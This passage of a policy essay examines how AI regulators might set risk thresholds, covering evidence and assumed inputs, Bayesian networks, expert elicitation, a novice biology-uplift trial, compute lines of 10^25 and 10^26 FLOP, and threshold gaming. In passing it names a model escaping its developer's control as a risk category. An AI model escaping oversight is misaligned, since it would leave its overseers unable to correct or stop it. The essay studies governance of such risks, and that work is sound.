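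The scores are approximate, since the researchers took them from the PDF of Anthropic's report. Even if both differences were off by two points in the direction that raises the ratio, the ratio would still be only 3.4. The bigger weakness is that a model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so its own contribution appears only in its successors' scores. Faster progress may also come from more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may deserve precautions whatever its cause.

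### Measured and assumed inputs

The three calculations mix observations with guesses, which a reader can easily miss once a formula has combined them.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide cyber harm per year | $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Estimate from surveys and security spending |
| Complete attacks by Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Measured on a practice network |
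| Split of cyber harm among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Assumed, and chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | Assumed |
| Criminals' access under vetting, compared with public release | 0.1% to 9% | Assumed |
| Effect of AI on each stage of a biological attack | None given | Missing |
| Capability scores of Claude models | 145 and 161 | Measured, then taken from a PDF |
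| Five times the trend for three months | 5 and 3 | Chosen to fit company wording |

The paper tests its total by varying the first input from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate for public access then ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, always above the benchmark. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the assumed inputs, so the true range is wider. The figure for vetted customers is the least reliable because it depends largely on the assumed level of access.

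### A small Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most company thresholds are yes-or-no lines without probabilities. They suggest using a *Bayesian network* to combine different kinds of evidence and update the result. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each *node* is an uncertain fact and each arrow, or *edge*, shows that one fact affects the chance of another.

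Their own illustration ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. A simpler version with invented numbers has two causes, the quality of the messages a model can write and the strength of the company's email filter. Before any testing, the analyst puts the chance that the model writes at expert level at 30 per cent and the chance that a company has a strong filter at 50 per cent. These are the priors. The analyst also needs the chance that an employee opens the email in each situation:

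| Message quality | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 2% |
| Expert | 40% | 10% |

On average across the filters, an employee opens 6 per cent of ordinary messages and 25 per cent of expert ones. The overall chance that an employee opens a message is therefore 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 25% = 11.7%.

Now the model passes a writing test. Suppose that 90 per cent of expert-level models would pass it and 20 per cent of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is expert-level rises to

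(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%,

and the chance that an employee opens the email rises to 18.5 per cent. If every company then installed a strong filter, it would fall to 7.3 per cent. An analyst can use the network in this way to see which change in the model or its surroundings would push the risk over a threshold, and which defence would bring it back.

The final figure still depends on the priors. If the analyst had started at 10 per cent for expert-level writing instead of 30, it would be 12.3 per cent, and starting at 50 per cent would give 21.5. If the threshold were 15 per cent, analysts starting at 10 and 50 per cent would disagree about whether the model exceeded it, even with the same test result.

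Jackson and colleagues say that such networks can give meaningful results from scarce data, citing uses in ecology and shipping. A network makes each guess visible and easy to replace, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning test results into probabilities. Yes-or-no nodes leave out partial success, and some of the available data may be biased, as when security companies overstate a threat they sell protection against.

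### Asking experts

Where data are missing, risk estimates have to come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. Jackson and colleagues name three methods. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In SHELF, experts make private judgements, discuss them and agree on one range of probabilities. In IDEA, experts also discuss their private estimates, but they then revise them privately and the organiser averages the results.

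These procedures try to limit some well-known biases. People tend to be overconfident, so the ranges they are 90 per cent sure of contain the truth much less than 90 per cent of the time. They stay too close to the first number they hear, and they overrate dangers that are vivid or recent. Experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them can provide little more evidence than one expert's opinion. Some experts' careers or funding depend on how seriously others take the risk.

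The risk of biological attacks is especially hard to estimate with these methods. Cooke's method needs test questions with known answers, and there are hardly any past attacks to ask about. An organiser can ask about laboratory accidents or ordinary experiments instead, but an expert who predicts those well may still be poor at predicting terrorism.

The method used to combine expert estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 per cent. The average is 4.7 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. The average depends mostly on the expert who said 20 per cent, who may be badly wrong or may be the only one to have noticed something important. A regulator should choose the method before seeing any estimates, and should publish all five.

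Confidence is a poor guide to how much weight an expert deserves. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for more confidence. If an expert puts the risk per release at 2 per cent with a weight of 50 cases, adding the 60 clean releases from the earlier example lowers the estimate to 0.9 per cent. With a weight of 500 cases, it falls only to 1.8 per cent. The more confident expert has more influence without necessarily knowing more, so a track record would be a better basis for the weights.

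In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) agree that rare and severe risks may require expert elicitation, but find that researchers have not explored its limits for advanced AI enough. They also warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork, although its result may still be disputed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

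The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

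The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

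Other results favoured AI. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

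Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it uses much more of the data.

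Those who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly say that these models did not turn beginners into capable virologists, since about 95 per cent of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks even with the classifiers off. But both intervals include large effects, so the trial does not show that AI gives no help. With a success rate of 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

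Someone who is worried can say that AI more likely helped than not, and that beginners who get further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. Nine beginners completed the core tasks, five of them without AI, so a lack of training does not always prevent success. A rough calculation from the later model's interval puts the chance that AI at least doubles success at about one in eight. That is too high to dismiss, but it is far too low to claim that the trial demonstrated a dangerous increase.

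The trial's age is a problem for both sides. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. People have also had more practice using AI since then. The result is good evidence about the models in the trial but weak evidence about those a regulator must classify in late 2026.

### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

Developers have often had to decide with evidence this inconclusive. In a *precautionary designation*, a developer applies the safeguards for a level before anyone has shown that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology in 2025 while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the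 definition. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026.

The main argument for precautionary thresholds is that proof of danger may come too late. The biology trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared the following February, after companies had released newer models. If a dangerous model without safeguards would harm society 20 times as much as unnecessary safeguards would, precaution is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 5 per cent. Precautionary thresholds also give developers a reason to test thoroughly. If a threshold applies only after danger is proven, a company benefits from running tests too weak to prove it.

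One objection to applying a threshold whenever testers cannot rule out a capability is that this changes the threshold. The definition may refer to a model that can help a beginner make a weapon, but the rule in practice covers any model that testers cannot show to be unable to do so. That group is larger, and its size depends on how good the tests are.

Suppose, as another invented example, that the threshold is a 20 per cent success rate on a practice attack, and a developer can rule it out only if the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is below 20 per cent. Ten attempts could never be enough, because even ten failures leave the bound at 26 per cent. Fourteen failures in a row would bring the bound just below 20 per cent, but a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all fourteen attempts only about half the time. With 60 attempts, the developer could allow up to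 six successes, and the same model would stay within that limit 97 per cent of the time. The objection is correct, but the developer can move the working threshold most of the way back by testing more.

More testing doesn't help when a threshold is worded too vaguely for any test to show whether a model has crossed it. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the CB-1 threshold, and that its higher threshold for new weapons, taken literally, already covered "many models". If developers assumed a model had crossed a threshold whenever they were unsure, nearly all new models would end up in the top tier, which would no longer separate the more dangerous ones from the rest. Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May.

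A regulator can make the precaution explicit by setting the working threshold lower from the start. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after testing and safeguards that users get around. Many company frameworks leave it out. Outsiders can argue about the size of a margin if it is stated, but this is harder when a company decides case by case how much doubt is enough.

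Regulators should also record whether a developer found that a model had reached a capability level or could not rule it out, since OpenAI has applied its High label in both situations. If a later drafter treated every High model that caused no harm as a case where the dangerous ability was present but harmless, the count would include models that may never have had the ability, and the estimated upper bound on the risk would be too low.

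## Placing the lines and choosing the number of tiers

To place a threshold, a regulator needs an estimate of the risk and also needs to know what the resulting duty costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a duty costs C for each model and would avert a share a of a harm of size H. If the chance that a model causes the harm is p, the duty prevents p × a × H of harm on average. It is worth its cost when p is above the *break-even probability*,

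p* = C / (a × H).

If an outside audit costs $2 million and would avert 20 per cent of a $1 billion harm, the break-even probability is $2 million ÷ $200 million, or 1 per cent.

That figure falls between the two estimates from the 60 clean releases. With the uniform prior, the estimated risk is 1.6 per cent per release, so the audit would prevent $3.2 million of harm per model and easily justify its cost. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is 0.8 per cent, so the audit would prevent only $1.6 million, less than its cost. Since the data are the same in both cases, the decision depends on what the analyst believed before seeing them.

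A regulator can still make a reasonable choice, because the two possible mistakes differ in size. Auditing wastes about $0.4 million per model if the lower estimate is right, while not auditing loses about $1.2 million if the higher one is. A regulator who gives both priors equal weight gets a risk of 1.2 per cent and would narrowly favour requiring the audit.

The other inputs are at least as uncertain as the risk. If the audit averted 10 per cent of the harm instead of 20, the break-even probability would double to 2 per cent. The size of the harm matters more because it can vary widely. If one disaster in ten cost $10 billion and the rest cost $1 billion, the average would be $1.9 billion, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.5 per cent, and the audit would be worthwhile under either prior.

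Turning the break-even probability into a number of operations takes one more estimate, which is how fast risk rises with training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the 60 models each used about 10^26 FLOP. The line belongs at the amount of compute where the risk reaches 1 per cent:

| Effect of ten times the compute | Line under the uniform prior | Line under the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
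| Ten times the risk | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Twice the risk | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The choice of prior moves the threshold by a factor of two if compute tracks risk closely, but almost tenfold if compute is a weak proxy for risk. The larger shift is about the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26, so two careful drafters could arrive at those different figures without disagreeing about any observed fact.

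### How many tiers the evidence can support

The same calculation gives a way to decide how many tiers a scheme needs. Each duty has its own break-even probability, and since the tiers are usually cumulative, a drafter should use the extra cost of each duty and the extra harm it averts. Some invented figures for a $1 billion harm:

| Duty | Extra cost per model | Extra share of harm averted | Break-even probability |
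|---|---|---|---|
| Send test results to the regulator | $50,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Pay for an outside audit | $2 million | 20% | 1% |
| Delay release for several months | $100 million | 50% | 20% |

Given the record of 60 clean releases, sending in test results is worthwhile under both priors, and the audit is a close call. The delay would be hard to justify for a typical model, because its break-even probability of 20 per cent is far above even the upper bound of 4.9 per cent. A delay might be right for a model with a newly discovered ability, because the old record hardly applies to it. These duties are different enough to need separate lines. Two duties with break-even probabilities of 1 and 1.3 per cent could share one, because no one can estimate the risk that finely.

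Records of harm can seldom confirm that two tiers really differ. Suppose models in the lower tier cause a serious incident 1 per cent of the time and models in the upper tier 3 per cent. A standard formula for the number of cases needed in each tier is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the tiers have the same rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 1 and 3 per cent, n is about 765 models per tier, or about 1,530 in total. Even distinguishing 1 per cent from 10 per cent would take roughly 100 models per tier.

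No AI regulator will have numbers like these soon. A scheme with five or six tiers would therefore rest on judgement at nearly every line, and regulators would not learn which lines were wrong even after years of experience. They can learn a little from more common events, such as evaluators finding a serious weakness in a model's safeguards. If evaluators found one in 20 per cent of lower-tier models and 40 per cent of upper-tier ones, about 80 models per tier would be enough to detect the difference, though a difference in weaknesses is only indirect evidence of a difference in harm.

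Google opposed extra tiers when the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023. One proposal would have set basic requirements for all foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses), with further rules for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems "at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google warned against too many overlapping layers with unclear boundaries. It could not tell how a foundation model that was not "very capable" differed from an ordinary general-purpose system, and argued that no one had identified a specific risk for the "at scale" tier to address.

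Google also rejected compute, training data and user numbers as ways to define the tiers. If the law had to have an extra tier, Google wanted it to be based on performance. It compared this to crash-testing cars rather than inspecting how factories build them. But it acknowledged that the benchmarks for this were still immature, and it wanted voluntary codes to define them. In 2023 that would have left the upper tier without a working threshold, which would have suited Google because its own models were likely to be in that tier.

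The objection to overlapping tiers is stronger than the objection to tiers in general. Tiers overlap when one depends on capability and another on user numbers, so a model can be in either, both or neither. Tiers that follow a single scale, each adding to the duties of the one below, avoid this problem. The final Act dropped the separate tier based on user numbers and made them one of the factors in Annex XIII.

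The main argument for graduated duties is that they avoid a large jump in cost at a single line. With only one line, the three duties in the table would all begin at once, and one more operation would cost a developer about $102 million. Three lines would reduce the largest jump only to $100 million. Adding a lower tier for paperwork barely changes the jump, so a drafter who wants to reduce it has to divide the expensive duty itself, for instance by requiring a two-week delay at one line and a longer delay at the next.

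### How many models each line will catch

A threshold that is workable when it covers five models may be unworkable when it covers 150, because the regulator has to read the reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million, which many more companies could afford than the roughly $104 million for a run of 10^26.

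Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, based their forecast on the total computing power that developers would use for AI. They took two estimates of its annual growth from different sources, 3.4 times and 6.3 times. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced a growth rate of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years, with the rest going to experiments and running models for users.

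Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. This division had followed a fairly regular pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 per cent of the compute. They assumed that the pattern would continue and that the largest model each year would use between 5 and 50 per cent of the total. They ran many simulations and counted the models above each threshold.

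| Line | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In April 2025 the lower line covered about 15 times as many models as the higher one. Under the median forecast, it would cover only twice as many by the end of 2028. If the forecast is right, the choice between the two lines will matter less each year for a regulator's workload.

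Under a fixed threshold, the number of models covered grows faster each year. A relative threshold, which moves with the technology, avoids this. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but a relative threshold can stop covering models that are still dangerous.

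The forecast differs from the number of models a law would cover. Some models are available only in China or generate only images or video, and these may fall outside the EU rules. But companies that modify someone else's model may become responsible for it. The forecast also probably misses some models, because its database includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely used or expensive to train.

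Events so far are consistent with the forecast, but this is weak evidence for it. Growth at a steady rate from 2 models above 10^26 in April 2025 towards the forecast range for 2028 would have given five to eight by the middle of 2026, when Mondaq counted "only a handful". Almost any forecast would have matched that count, because the ranges spread out only later.

The evidence about the assumptions is better, but less favourable. Kumar and Manning expected developers to keep using most of their training compute for models close in size to the largest one. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. If other developers have done the same, the number of models above 10^26 in 2028 could be near the bottom of the forecast range or below it. This will be difficult to check because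 most companies keep their training totals secret and public databases rely on outsiders' estimates.

### Borrowed numbers

Drafters who lack evidence for a number often take one from an earlier text. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the models' test results. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In January 2025 his administration used 10^26 again to identify "controlled models" in a rule on exporting AI technology. The next administration dropped both measures, but the state laws adopted 10^26. California's act left out the lower threshold for biology.

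The same threshold has therefore triggered notices to the government, export controls and published safety plans. These duties differ greatly in cost, and their break-even probabilities should too, so a threshold that suits one law may not suit another. Suppose 10^26 was the right threshold for a cheap notice with a break-even probability of 0.1 per cent, and that ten times the compute means ten times the risk. A duty with a break-even probability of 1 per cent would then belong at 10^27.

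Borrowing another state's line has advantages. If several states use the same line, a developer needs only one count, and the later states avoid the cost of a study. This will matter more if Congress acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None of them would override stronger state laws, so a federal line at a different number would apply alongside the state ones. But consistency with other laws is not evidence that their number is right.

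The definition of a catastrophe has spread in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as California's earlier act, 50 people or $1 billion. So does a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which had supported the California act, circulated in Congress in 2026.

California uses the figures to determine which risks a large developer has to assess and write about, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may block a model. Under the draft, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the risk must also be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The magazine objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

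That criticism shows that a threshold can have a different effect when it is reused for another purpose. In a planning duty, a high threshold keeps companies focused on the worst risks and does little damage because other laws still cover smaller harms, but in an emergency power it prevents officials from acting on anything below it. Anthropic could answer that stopping a product is a drastic step that should require a severe danger. That is a good reason for a high threshold, though not for this particular one. Setting 50 people beside $1 billion also implies a value of $20 million for each death or serious injury. A drafter who borrows both figures should at least decide whether that value makes sense.

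### The dispute over 10^25

The same draft bill would have treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in an October post on X, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

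Anthropic defended the draft as a starting point. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as writing that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that parts of it could be improved. thezvi attacked the bill from the opposite side to Sacks, arguing that it was far too weak to justify overriding state laws.

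Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed line. Smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems. The largest laboratories could absorb these costs more easily, so the rule might protect them from competition.

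Anthropic responded with figures that AI companies normally keep secret. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pre-training loss, which is equivalent to the perplexity score OpenAI had proposed, and said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, explained the consequences for policy the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier and some had used far less than that amount.

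McCandlish concluded that a line at 10^26 could miss very capable models, because much recent progress had come from better algorithms and he expected this to continue as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's act, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. He thought the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently, though he acknowledged he could not see the rivals' figures.

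Sacks and McCandlish could both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. For Sacks, the frontier was the largest training runs, while McCandlish was talking about the most capable models, some of which apparently came from smaller runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, where Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that several Opus models were below 10^26, while the larger Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10^26.

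Anthropic's disclosure weakens the claim that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier, because the gap is less than tenfold for most of its 2026 models. Nobody outside the company has checked this, and Anthropic had a bill to defend. But the disclosure gave competitors useful information, and the rule it supports would put more Claude models under regulation, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the disclosure.

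The disclosure also matters for existing state law, because some of the duties in California's act attach to particular models. According to the National Law Review, a large developer must publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model. A model below the line is not a frontier model, however capable it is. McCandlish claimed that relying on this line had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the act also sets a high bar for the harm that makes an incident reportable, so the line may not have been the only obstacle.

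Sacks's concern about small firms is a good argument against a line based on compute alone. By Clark's estimates, a $2 million audit would add about 20 per cent to the computing bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 2 per cent for a run of 10^26. Computing has become cheaper since 2024, so the first percentage is probably higher now. But Anthropic's recommendation, as McCandlish described it, concerns large developers. For a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue, the figure California uses, the same audit would cost at most 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue.

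Sacks's word "eventually" therefore matters. A bill with a strict company-size test won't cover start-ups until they have become big companies, but if the test is weak or missing, falling compute prices will bring more of them under the bill each year. The burden on small firms depends more on that test than on whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26, so Congress could lower the threshold and protect start-ups in the same bill.

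### What compute accounting would settle

Part of this dispute is about facts that developers know and the public doesn't. An agreed method of counting would show how far below 10^26 the Claude models were and whether any company's largest run has reached 10^27. Without one, even a total that a developer reports honestly can be hard to interpret.

A hypothetical model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. Its developer then adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further pre-training and releases the result as a new version.

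| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The new version, with everything that went into it | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Only the further training for the new version | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The first version, with the same chip time but 8-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |

American laws settle some of these questions. California's act counts later fine-tuning and modification, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X that backslashN cites. It is harder to decide how to count training that several versions share. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models' knowledge of recent events and speculated that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards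 came from one training run. If so, a developer should count the shared run in full for each version, because otherwise a long series of small updates could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

The last row of the table concerns number format. Chips can do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is less precise but usually about twice as fast. Nesov puts the speedup at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. The laws count operations the same way in either format, so a developer could double or halve its total by changing format, while using the same chips for the same time and producing a similar model. Nesov assumed 8-bit training when he estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, and he revised this after the disclosure. A law could require developers to report the format alongside the total, or it could convert all totals to 16-bit equivalents.

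A usable declaration would list any teacher model and each training stage, along with the stage's number format and the earlier model it started from. Developers could send it to a regulator in confidence, since competitors would learn a lot from it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That disclosure would help track the pace of research, but it would not show how any particular model was trained.

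Good accounting would also make a lower line easier to enforce. At Clark's assumed speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^25 in the same time would take only 2,500 chips. Far more companies have a cluster of that size, so it would be harder for an inspector to find the relevant ones by looking for giant data centres. backslashN raised this worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

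No accounting method can show that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, or correct a measure that ranks models in the wrong order. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this ranking problem with pre-training loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning. In his example, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 149 for o3. A limit anywhere between those two losses would stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Moving the limit won't fix such a reversal, so a regulator who finds one needs a different measure.

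### Bunching near a threshold

When consequences jump at a threshold, people have a reason to influence the measurement. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. The economist Cody Tuttle, in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found that the share of cases recorded at or just above 280 grams rose sharply afterward. Dealers had no reason to start carrying slightly more than the new threshold. Tuttle traced the change to prosecutors, who have some discretion over how much of an operation's drugs to attribute to one defendant.

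The increase was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants, and differences in criminal history or in the amount of drugs seized did not explain it. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of prosecutors seemed to be responsible. The bunching declined after 2013, when the Supreme Court made the weight harder to adjust by requiring juries to find the facts behind a mandatory minimum beyond reasonable doubt.

In AI the developer usually controls the measurement and benefits from a low figure, so the bunching should appear just below the line. Suppose the line is at 10^26 FLOP and developers trained 20 models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, about one would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Four or more would do so by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so a regulator who found four should ask why. A shortage of models just above the line would strengthen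 the suspicion. The cause could still be innocent, such as several companies renting similar clusters for similar periods.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't look much like bunching. Many of its models were well below 10^26, and a company trying to avoid the rule would be unlikely to campaign for a lower threshold. A large developer also has little reason to weaken its best model to avoid a duty that costs $2 million, but it might do so to avoid a delay that would cost $100 million. Regulators should therefore look for bunching mainly where the expensive duties begin.

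Capability test results can bunch below a threshold without any change to the model. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds at least twice in ten attempts, and its true success rate is 20 per cent. It would stay below the threshold in 38 per cent of tests. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest result, the chance of reporting a result below the threshold would rise to 76 per cent. A log of every test run, including abandoned ones, would prevent this selective reporting.

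Models could also bunch above a line, because an official who wanted authority over a particular model could count compute from a failed run, or from a teacher model of doubtful relevance, towards its total. Prosecutors can similarly attribute more of a conspiracy's drugs to one person. Fixed accounting rules restrain both developers and officials. A low-cost filing requirement at half the main threshold would also help, because a regulator who hears only about models above 10^26 cannot notice a cluster just below it.

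## What happened when the sentencing guidelines became advisory

Counting rules restrain officials only if they have to act on the count. Federal judges had to do so from 1987 until 12 January 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guideline ranges advisory because binding ranges violated the constitutional right to a jury. The Court did not find that advisory ranges lead to better sentences, so its decision is not evidence that AI thresholds would work better as advice.

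### The constitutional problem

A federal criminal defendant can insist that a jury decide the facts that make up the crime, and the prosecution must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Under the guidelines, the judge then found further facts, such as the full weight of drugs involved, and needed only to consider them more likely than not. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. The ruling left unclear which maximum applied when a statute allowed ten years but binding guidelines allowed only four or five.

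In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the defendant had pleaded guilty to a kidnapping that carried up to ten years in prison, but Washington's state sentencing rules set a standard range of 49 to 53 months. The judge gave him 90 months after finding that he had acted with "deliberate cruelty". The Supreme Court ruled that a judge could not exceed the longest sentence available on the facts that a defendant had admitted or a jury had found, which was 53 months for Blakely.

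The federal guidelines worked in the same way, and the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Booker* (2005) shows how much a sentence could depend on a judge's findings. A jury heard evidence that Booker had about 92.5 grams of crack in his duffel bag, and convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams with intent to sell it. With his criminal record, the guidelines range was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found that he had probably possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to between 360 months and life. Booker got 360 months, more than eight years above the top of the range that the jury's verdict supported.

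The guidelines allowed departures, but the Court held that this did not leave the judge free to go up to the statutory maximum, because the law did not permit a departure in most cases. An appeals court would have reversed a judge who ignored the range in a case as ordinary as Booker's.

The problem was that the ranges were binding. When a judge chooses freely within the limits of a statute, no jury has to find the facts behind the choice. The statute allowed anything from ten years to life for Booker's crime. Once the ranges were advisory, a judge could still find the extra 566 grams by the same standard of proof and impose 30 years, but was no longer required to impose a sentence that long.

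### How the Court chose the remedy

Five justices found the violation, and a different group of five chose the remedy. Only Justice Ginsburg was in both groups. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion on the violation, wanted to keep the ranges binding and have juries find the facts that raised them.

Justice Breyer, the former member of the Sentencing Commission, wrote the opinion on the remedy. He thought juries could not easily find the facts that sentences depended on. In a robbery case, they might have to decide whether the defendant had brandished a gun and how badly a victim was hurt, while the defendant was still arguing that he had not been there. In a fraud case, they would have to calculate the loss. Prosecutors would also gain power, because a judge could not count drugs that prosecutors had left out of the charges. Two people caught with the same 566 grams could get very different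 sentences if one prosecutor charged the full weight and another charged only 10 grams.

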